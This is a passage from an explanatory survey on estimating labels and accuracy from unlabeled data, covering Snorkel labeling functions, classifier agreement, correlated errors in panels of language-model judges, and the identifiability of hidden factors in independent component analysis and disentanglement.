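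The final classifier can label examples that the functions miss. For example, all 33 labeling functions abstained on a sentence reporting that a patient developed a muscle disease after receiving magnesium, but the classifier identified the link between the two.

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues prove that the final classifier's error falls with more unlabeled data at the same rate as it would with more hand-labeled data. Halving the remaining error takes roughly four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the label model describes the votes correctly and that, once we know how the functions voted, the text tells us nothing more about the label. Taken literally, the second assumption means that the text can't help with a sentence on which every function abstained, although such sentences are one of the main reasons to train a final classifier.

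The scores below are F1 scores from the Snorkel experiments. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real cases that a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Task | Earlier heuristic | Label model alone | Final classifier | Classifier trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in abstracts | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in health records | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | – |
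| Chemicals that cause diseases | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

Estimating the functions' accuracies accounts for only a small part of these good results. When Ratner and colleagues trained the final classifier on a plain average of the votes instead, it scored 0.5 to 5.5 points lower across six tasks.

Accuracy estimates change a label only when votes conflict and the weights overturn the majority. The best weight for a source that is right with probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.20 for rater A at 90%, 1.39 for B at 80% and 0.85 for C at 70%. B and C have a combined weight of 2.24, so they outvote A and the weighted vote always matches the majority. If A were right 95% of the time, its weight would be 2.94, so the weighted vote would always follow A and be right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the majority. Most of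 the Snorkel tasks had fewer than two votes per example, so they had few conflicts to resolve.

Ratner and colleagues also tested Snorkel on biomedical researchers, most of whom had never extracted information from text. In one day, 14 of them learned to write labeling functions for the married-couples task, with about two and a half hours to write their own. Their classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for classifiers trained on about 2,500 examples, seven hours' worth of hand labeling. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and eight participants matched or beat the hand-labeled approach. The participants had a small labeled set for checking their functions, so the study shows that rules can save labeling time, but not that people can write good rules without any labels.

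### Rules that copy each other

Users of Snorkel often write labeling functions that overlap, such as two searches for nearly the same phrase. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five of ten functions are identical and right 50% of the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent will rate the identical ones 100% accurate and the good ones 50%.

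This is the common-feature problem again, with the copies' shared vote as the common feature. The five copies always agree, while the five good functions disagree on about 5% of examples. The data therefore fit slightly better if the hidden answer is assumed to be the copies' vote rather than the truth.

One remedy is to include dependencies between labeling functions in the label model. Users can declare that one function duplicates another or corrects its mistakes. For example, a search for "not worth" corrects a search for "worth". Snorkel can also look for correlated pairs automatically. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 functions written by the study's participants, the label model with Snorkel's selected correlations reached an F1 of 56.6, while the best individual participant's label model reached 50.0.

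But modeling dependencies can also make the results worse. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, wrote 135 word-based rules for movie reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They used the true labels to rank possible dependencies by strength, then added the strongest ones to the label model. On the movie reviews, the first 5 to 15 dependencies helped very slightly. Adding more, all of which made sense to a human reader, lowered the final classifier's score by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other, compared with ignoring dependencies. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

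Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the rules were already nearly independent, so that a more complicated model mostly added errors. They recommend modeling few dependencies, if any, and keeping a small labeled set to compare label models. Their result doesn't contradict Ratner and colleagues' example, because five exact copies are a much stronger dependency than "great" and "nothing great". But someone without labels has to decide which situation they are in. In the ten-function example, the good functions determine the hidden answer if the label model allows the five copies to depend on each other, but the copies determine it if the model allows the five good functions to depend on each other instead.

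Training can also fail when each rule votes for only one answer. Chatterjee and colleagues consider data in which "yes" examples trigger only rules for "yes", but "no" examples trigger rules for both. Even from a good starting point, training can drift toward giving every example the same label, especially if one class is much more common. To prevent this, they ask whoever wrote each rule roughly how often it is right, and penalize the label model for departing from these guesses. They found that even crude guesses make training more stable.

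### Three views and any number of classes

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend the argument from votes to numerical scores and from two classes to any number. They show how to estimate a trained model's average loss, the penalty it receives for wrong or unsure predictions, on new data without labeling any of it. The model must use three views of each example and add the results, for instance the outputs of three neural networks. The estimate is possible if the views are independent given the label in the new data, even if those data are very different from the training data and the model is badly wrong about them.

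Let h₁ be the list of scores that the first view gives to the classes, and let M₁ be the table of average scores for each true class. M₂ and M₃ are the same for the other views, and π contains the shares of the classes. Two views reveal only the product

E[h₁h₂ᵀ] = M₁ · diag(π) · M₂ᵀ

where diag(π) is a matrix with the class shares on its diagonal. Many combinations of tables give the same product, just as many pairs of accuracies gave 0.48. Steinhardt and Liang note that exact recovery from two views is impossible, although an upper limit on the error is probably obtainable. Three views also reveal, for every combination of scores i, j and l,

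Σₖ πₖ · (M₁)ᵢₖ · (M₂)ⱼₖ · (M₃)ₗₖ

and if the views distinguish the classes well enough, only one set of tables fits all these numbers, apart from the order of the classes.

The label-swap ambiguity leaves that order undetermined, so Steinhardt and Liang calculate the loss under the naming of the classes that makes it lowest, which they call the "optimistic risk". It equals the true loss only if the model's own naming of the classes is already roughly right.

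The number of examples needed grows with the number of classes and the rarity of the rarest class, but not with the number of parameters in the model. It is also larger when the views barely distinguish two classes, and infinite when they don't distinguish them at all.

Steinhardt and Liang also relax the independence condition. People write the digit 4 in more than one style, and the style affects all three views, so the views aren't independent given the digit. The views only need to be independent within each subclass, such as one style of 4, if the scores are detailed enough to tell the subclasses apart and we know which digit each subclass belongs to.

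For the politicians' statements, the subclasses would be the four combinations of party and truth. Rules that respond only to party can't separate true statements from false ones within a party, because both get the same votes on average. More informative views might recover all four groups, but there would still be six ways to choose which two contain the true statements, and only outside knowledge could show which choice is right.

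## What does agreement between classifiers show about their accuracy?

Agreement between classifiers can help estimate their accuracy on data that nobody has labeled. Disagreement gives a lower limit on their errors without any further assumption. If two classifiers give different answers to an example, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of examples, their error rates add up to at least 20%, and the worse classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time. Agreement gives no upper limit, because two copies of a bad classifier never disagree. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how often classifiers make the same mistake.

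### Contradictions between categories

If classifiers' answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even when the correct answers are unknown. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such contradictions to estimate the error rates of classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Each category has several classifiers, and two kinds of logical rule link the categories. In the first, two categories exclude each other (nothing is both a city and an animal), and in the second, one category contains another (every cat is an animal).

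Their method treats the true categories and the classifiers' error rates as unknowns, and looks for values that violate a list of rules as little as possible. Some rules cover agreement and require a classifier that isn't making an error to match the truth. Others cover contradictions, so a classifier that labels a phrase a city when it is an animal is making an error. All values lie between 0 and 1, so a rule can be partly violated. Suppose a classifier gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.9 of being a city, and the current estimate that it is an animal is 0.8. The penalty is then 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 − e = 0.7 − e, where e is the classifier's error rate. Raising e lowers the penalty, but so does lowering the estimate that a jaguar is an animal. The penalties from all the other phrases and classifiers determine how much the error rate and the estimate each change.

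Logical rules can also resolve the label-swap ambiguity, which the agreement rules leave open. For example, "Tuesday" is neither a city nor an animal, so reversing every true answer would make it both, which the logical rules forbid. Where the logical rules don't resolve the ambiguity, Platanios and colleagues assume that most classifiers are right more often than not.

They tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers and added up the absolute errors in the six estimated error rates. For seven mutually exclusive categories, the total averaged 0.152, or about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 0.229 for the best earlier method and 0.238 for treating the majority vote as the truth. For a set of categories with both kinds of rule, the total was 0.180, compared with 0.291 for the best earlier method.

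The rules expose only mistakes that lead to contradictions. If all six classifiers label "Amazon" a city and not a river, they agree and break no rule.

### Two runs of the same training

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the training examples. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice with different random choices and compared the two runs' predictions on unlabeled test images. The runs disagreed on about as many images as each got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, runs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of images and were wrong on 33.7%. When the runs also learned from separate training images, the figures were 34.8% and 33.6%.

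Two networks that are each wrong on 34% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of the images, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why their disagreement rate matches their error rate. With two classes, the rates are equal only if exactly half of each network's mistakes are on images the other also gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training the network many times and recording what share of the runs give each answer to each image. The runs are calibrated if these shares match how often the answers are correct. For example, among images that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog", 80% must really be cats. On those images:

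- two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%;
- a run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which makes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

Suppose that among images labeled "cat" by a share q of a classifier's runs, the same share q are cats. Two runs then disagree on an average of 2q(1 − q) of these images, and the average error rate is also 2q(1 − q). If this holds for every q, average disagreement equals average error over the whole collection. But if 80% of runs label each image in a group "cat" and only 60% of the images are cats, the runs would still disagree on 32% of them, while their error rate would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

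Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The average disagreement is the error rate the runs would have if their own probabilities were correct, so assuming calibration comes close to assuming the conclusion. Checking calibration requires labels for the same data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper.

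Calibration on familiar data is also a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10's own test images. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found therefore seems to be real, but calibration doesn't fully explain it, so it is hard to predict where it will fail. Jiang and colleagues found exceptions when the style of the pictures changed, such as when they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches.

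### Predicting accuracy on changed data

A changed setting is where an estimate without labels would be most useful, because the accuracy measured during development may no longer apply. Miller and colleagues had found that if many models are tested on both the original data and a changed version, their two accuracies often lie close to a straight line, after a rescaling. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so they use it to find the line:

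1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original data and on the new data.
2. Rescale every percentage with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and fit the line Φ⁻¹(new) = a·Φ⁻¹(original) + b.
3. Put a network's accuracy on labeled original data into this formula to predict its accuracy on the new data.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, and the formula gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

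On eight kinds of changed data where the pattern held, the best version of the method estimated accuracy with average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave average errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points.

The pattern broke down on images of cancer tissue and on pictures from wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement lay close to a line and predictions were off by about 5 points. Users can often notice this kind of failure without labels by plotting the agreement rates. But a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection built to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement rates lay almost perfectly on a line, but its slope was 0.84, while the slope for accuracy was 0.77. This was the dataset with the 3.9-point error. For classifiers other than neural networks, such as random forests, the two lines generally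 differ.

No theorem explains why the lines coincide for neural networks. Agreement also can't reveal a change in which answers count as correct. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a malignant tumor, the networks still give the same answers to the same images, so their agreement stays the same while their accuracy changes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often use language models to judge text, and a panel of models from different companies might avoid any one model's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

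The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates who voted independently on items of similar difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they voted independently. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

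To express this as a number of votes, Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and measured how strongly these errors went together for each pair of judges. The average correlation φ was 0.391. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. Kohli found similar results on three other tasks.

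| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

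Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, did worse than a simple majority vote on the first task and slightly better on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks, but identifying that judge requires labels.

Using models from different companies made little difference, since errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Some of the answers counted as correct are disputable because people disagreed about them too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

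Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better and were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. With that correlation, when one of two judges with 92% accuracy is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

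The effective number of votes describes how much the average vote varies, and it doesn't predict accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open-weight ones, and the mixed panel had 3.8 effective votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

Shared mistakes also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of responses was better than another, first counting every vote as separate evidence and then counting each item once. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only with the first method.

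Both studies needed the correct answers to measure how strongly errors go together, because the votes alone show only how often judges agree.

### What the votes leave open

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what a panel's answers reveal if judges may share mistakes in any way at all. They try to estimate only θ, the share of items whose true label is "yes". Let f₁(r) be the probability that the panel gives a pattern of answers r when the truth is "yes", and f₀(r) the probability when it is "no". The observed frequency of each pattern is

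P(r) = θ·f₁(r) + (1 − θ)·f₀(r)

This equation always has a solution in which f₁ and f₀ both equal P, meaning that the answers are unrelated to the truth. This solution works for every θ from 0 to 1. Suppose all the judges answer "yes" to the same 700 of 1,000 items and "no" to the rest. They may all be right, and then 70% of the items really are "yes". Or they may all be responding to something unrelated, such as the length of the text, and then the true share could be anything. Adding more judges or items doesn't show which explanation is correct.

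Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges' answers are independent given the truth. Under this assumption, judges whose answers had nothing to do with the truth would agree only by chance, so any further agreement must come from the hidden true label. Without the assumption, shared mistakes explain the agreement equally well.

The uninformative solution remains even if we assume that judges answer "yes" at least as often when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no", because the two rates can be equal. Chen and colleagues show that stricter versions of the assumption, which compare the whole distribution of votes, fail for the same reason.

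What does help is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose we know that a judge answers "yes" to at least a share a of the true "yes" items, and "no" to at least a share b of the others. Let w be the share of all items to which it answers "yes". True "yes" items alone produce at least θa "yes" answers, so θ is at most w/a. The other items produce at least (1 − θ)b "no" answers, so 1 − w is at least (1 − θ)b. Together,

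1 − (1 − w)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

Chen and colleagues apply this to judgments of whether text is toxic. On 1,000 examples with expert labels, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all examples and 79.5% of the toxic ones, and cleared 87.1% of the rest. The bounds on the share of toxic examples are 1 − 0.438/0.871 = 0.497 and 0.562/0.795 = 0.707, and the true share was 0.650. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 to the panel didn't narrow the range, because their own bounds were wider. When they allowed for sampling error in a and b, the range widened to 0.468–0.744.

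The range is wide because the formula treats a and b as minimums. If they were known exactly, the share would be a single value, (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1) = 0.433/0.666 = 0.650. In either case, a and b come from labeled examples and must still hold for the unlabeled ones. Kirsch and Gal raised the same difficulty about calibration.

### Modeling the shared mistakes

A method can assume that shared mistakes follow a particular pattern, a middle ground between full independence and arbitrary dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) does this for repeated answers from one model. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question was correct. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments from one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent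 ones. A statistical model that assumes independence given the truth therefore greatly understated the uncertainty. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings.

Zhang and Martinez instead let the probability of acceptance vary from item to item, around one average for right answers and another for wrong ones. A judge may accept a convincing wrong answer nine times out of ten, for example. One extra number describes how much the probabilities vary. On the balanced set, this raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value to 90%, both for the proportion of right answers and for the rate of accepting wrong ones.

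The data determine the unknowns only under certain conditions:

- The judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones.
- Each item needs at least three judgments if the correlation between them is known. If it is unknown, four can leave two solutions, and five are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.
- The acceptance probabilities must follow a particular family of curves (beta distributions), with the same correlation for right and wrong answers.

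Without the last condition, the result of Chen and colleagues applies again. Labels for some items improve the estimate of how many answers are right. But when a judge accepts right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, these labels don't help identify which answers are right.

For panels of different models, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the links between each pair of judges. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

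exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes "yes", and Wⱼₖ how strongly judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. If W is the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If W differs, then the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the label.

A rule that assumes judges are independent can provably keep making mistakes however many judges it has, while a rule that uses their dependence becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In a simple example, every judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, but most judges vote the same way on true items, in either direction, and split on false ones. A single judge's vote carries no information about the label, but the size of the majority reveals it.

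With six language models as judges and no labels used for fitting, the method was more accurate than both kinds of majority vote.

| Task | Pairwise links that depend on the label | Weighted majority | Plain majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 72% | 69% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 68% | 61% | 60% |

With four judges, the method must estimate 21 unknown numbers, but the 16 possible sets of votes provide only 15 independent frequencies, so four judges can't be enough. With six judges, there are 43 unknowns and 63 independent frequencies. The method also assumes that judges influence each other's votes only in pairs, and Balasubramanian and colleagues haven't proved that their fitting procedure finds the right values.

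The hidden label that the method finds may not be the truth, as with the rules that tracked politicians' parties. Classifiers may all agree on some items and split on others simply because some items are easier. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the model on a small labeled set.

Hossain and colleagues use labels to choose the voting method. They found that the best method depends on whether most judges share the same mistakes or only a small group does. If only a small group does, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. They therefore trained a program to choose among four voting methods using a small set of trusted answers. Given 100 labeled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims, it chose the plain majority vote every time.

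## When can hidden factors be recovered from unlabeled data?

The methods for combining votes look for one hidden label behind the data. Most data have many hidden factors, however, and independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover all of them at once by assuming that they vary independently. Hyvärinen and Oja introduce it with an example in *Independent Component Analysis* (2000). Two people speak at the same time in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

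- x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
- x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the voices at one moment, and the weights depend on how far each speaker is from each microphone. Anyone who knew the weights could solve the two equations for the voices. ICA has to find both the weights and the voices from the recordings alone.

Suppose the voices s₁ and s₂ are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the recordings are x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. Knowing one voice doesn't help to predict the other, but knowing one recording does. For example, when x₁ reaches its maximum of 5, both voices must be at 1, so x₂ must be 3. Plotted against each other, the two voices fill a square and the two recordings fill a parallelogram. Its edges run in the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1), which are the weights of the first and second voices in the two recordings.

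The edges don't show which voice is first, so the order of the sources remains unknown. Their scale and sign are unknown too, because doubling a voice and halving its weights, or flipping the sign of both, would produce the same recordings.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave the general condition for recovering sources from recordings of their mixtures. Suppose the sources are independent and non-constant, at most one is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), and the mixture is linear and invertible. If some linear combinations of the recordings are independent of each other, then each is one of the sources, apart from order and scale.

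The proof depends on a fact about probability described in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021). Two linear combinations of independent quantities can be independent of each other only if every quantity that appears in both is Gaussian. So two independent outputs could each contain some of both voices only if both voices were Gaussian. Separation still works if only one source is Gaussian, because two outputs that shared only that source would be correlated.

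### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

Suppose now that both voices follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π)·exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the center, so the plotted points form a round cloud without edges. Rotating the cloud by 45° gives two new signals:

- y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
- y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Since y₁² + y₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new signals have exactly the same density as the old ones and are also independent. The recordings are weighted sums of the new signals as well, with x₁ = (5y₁ + y₂)/√2 and x₂ = (3y₁ − y₂)/√2. Even unlimited recordings fit both explanations equally well, although y₁ and y₂ each contain both voices. Every other rotation angle gives another explanation, so this ambiguity is much worse than swapping the signals' names.

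If the voices are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same rotation turns the square into a diamond. When y₁ is at its maximum, y₂ must be 0, so the new signals are no longer independent.

ICA programs often search for the combinations of recordings that look least Gaussian, because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals are. One measure is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal and −1.2 for an evenly spread one. An equal mixture of two independent, evenly spread signals has a kurtosis of −0.6, so a program can recover the separate signals by searching for the combinations whose kurtosis is furthest from 0.

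### Nonlinear mixtures

Few kinds of data are weighted sums of their causes. A camera, for example, turns an object's position and lighting into pixels nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the data are x = f(s), where s are the sources and f can be any smooth, invertible function, independence no longer determines the sources. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes one way to construct a false solution.

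Suppose a program draws circles. It picks a size and a brightness independently, and each is a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely. Now make two new factors in three steps:

1. Convert each number to a value on a bell curve with Φ⁻¹, the function that Baek and colleagues used to rescale accuracies.
2. Rotate the pair by 45°, as above.
3. Convert both results back to numbers between 0 and 1 with Φ.

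Take a circle with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5. The first step converts these to Gaussian values, 1.28 and 0. The second rotates them to 0.91 and −0.91, and the third converts them back to numbers between 0 and 1, giving 0.82 and 0.18. The new factors are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A second program that picked the new factors at random, undid the three steps and drew the circle would produce the same pictures equally often, but each of its factors would depend on both size and brightness. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because the first step makes them Gaussian.

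An older construction, by Darmois, makes the problem even clearer. It leaves the first microphone's recording unchanged and replaces each value of the second with its percentile among the second's values at all the moments when the first recorded the same value. These percentiles are evenly spread from 0 to 1 whatever the first microphone recorded, so they are independent of the first recording. The first recording then counts as an independent factor, although it contains both voices. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that any observed variable could be one of the hidden factors by this standard.

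### Disentanglement

Researchers who train neural networks to find hidden factors call the goal disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor, such as the size of the circle, changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement from unlabeled data is impossible without further assumptions. For any set of two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one. In the circle example, a method that has only the pictures can't tell which of the two sets of factors produced them, so its representation can't be disentangled for both.

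Real data might still have some structure that a good method could use. To find out, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and then reconstructs the image from them. Each method adds a training penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. The researchers tried six penalty strengths for each method on seven sets of images with known factors, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

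The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one.

Good runs are also hard to recognize without labels, because all six measures of disentanglement require knowing the true factors or how the images were made. Scores that don't require labels, such as how well a model reconstructs its images, didn't reliably predict disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings that had scored best in earlier runs. When the data set and the measure stayed the same, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

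### Using time or context

The false solutions above rely on all observations coming from one unchanging distribution. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) showed that sources can sometimes be recovered if their distributions change over time. The method divides a recording into segments and trains a neural network to guess which segment each moment came from. If the segments are equally long, the best possible guesses depend on the differences log p₂(x) − log p₁(x), log p₃(x) − log p₁(x) and so on, where pᵢ is the density of the recorded data in segment i.

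The density of x in a segment depends on the density of the sources and on how much the mixture f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The stretching is the same in every segment, so it cancels out when we subtract. Suppose both voices are Gaussian with variance 1 in the first minute, and only the first speaker is twice as loud in the second minute, which makes that voice's variance 4. Then

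log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = ⅜s₁² − ln 2

A network that guesses the minute as well as possible must therefore compute s₁², however complicated the mixture is. If only the second speaker is louder in the third minute, the network must also compute s₂². When several voices change at once, it computes weighted sums of such terms, which ordinary linear ICA can separate. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign lost by squaring can also be recovered in cases like this, up to an overall flip for each source. Only the order of the sources and a possible stretching of each one's scale also remain undetermined.

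This requires a smooth, invertible mixture that does not change, sources that are independent of each other within each segment, and enough segments in which the sources change in different ways. If the two speakers always became louder together, the network would learn only s₁² + s₂², which is the same for every rotation of the two voices.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea from time to any extra observed variable, such as a class label or a country. The factors must be independent once we know this variable, and their distributions must depend on it strongly enough. For n factors, each with k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires the variable to take at least nk + 1 different values. Ten factors whose mean and variance both change would need at least 21. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the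 rotation problem returns.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments, their method recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95. Three similar methods that didn't use the extra variable failed. Khemakhem and colleagues also found a weakness in the segment-guessing method. If one signal alone shows which segment a moment came from, the network can guess well without separating the sources. They first claimed that their own theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to written text, which consists of separate words.

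### Pairs that differ in few factors

Pairs of examples that are mostly the same can also help. If the earlier circle, with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5, changes only in brightness, to 0.9, then one number changes in the true description, but both change in the rotated description, from (0.82, 0.18) to (0.97, 0.50). Someone who knows that only one factor differs between the two pictures can reject the rotated description without knowing which factor it was.

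*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that such pairs are enough to recover all the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each one. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that some of them stay exactly the same within a pair, and that the number that change is known. It must also be possible to isolate each factor by comparing pairs. For example, if the pictures in one pair share size and color and those in another share size and position, size is the only factor that stays the same within both pairs. If size and color always changed together, no comparison could separate them.

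To test this, they trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets, including photographs of a robot arm. Their method estimated from the data how many factors had changed in each pair, and it reliably learned disentangled representations. They could also pick good models without using the true factors, which had been impossible with single images. Contrastive learning also uses pairs, but it usually aims to recover only what the two members share.

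### Sparse connections

Zheng and colleagues assume that each source influences only some of the observed variables, which removes the need for an extra variable or pairs. For every source, there must be a group of observed variables that have only that source in common. Suppose there are three speakers and three microphones. Microphone A picks up speakers 1 and 2, B picks up 2 and 3, and C picks up 1 and 3. Then A and C have only speaker 1 in common, A and B only speaker 2, and B and C only speaker 3.

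Under some technical conditions, a program can recover the sources by choosing the explanation with the fewest connections between sources and measurements, because false explanations usually mix sources and so need more connections. Under similar conditions, this also works for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources. But the method assumes that each microphone picks up only some of the speakers, which is false in most rooms.

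The connections can also be sparse over time. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, give the example of a video in which a person steers a robot near a tree and a ball. The steering directly affects only the robot. If a program used the sum of the robot's and the tree's positions as one factor and the robot's position as another, the steering would affect both. Choosing the description with the fewest influences rules this out. Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent at each moment given the past and the person's actions, that the past and the actions influence the factors in varied enough ways, and that the pattern of influences distinguishes the factors. They tested the method only on simulated data.

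### Concepts in language models

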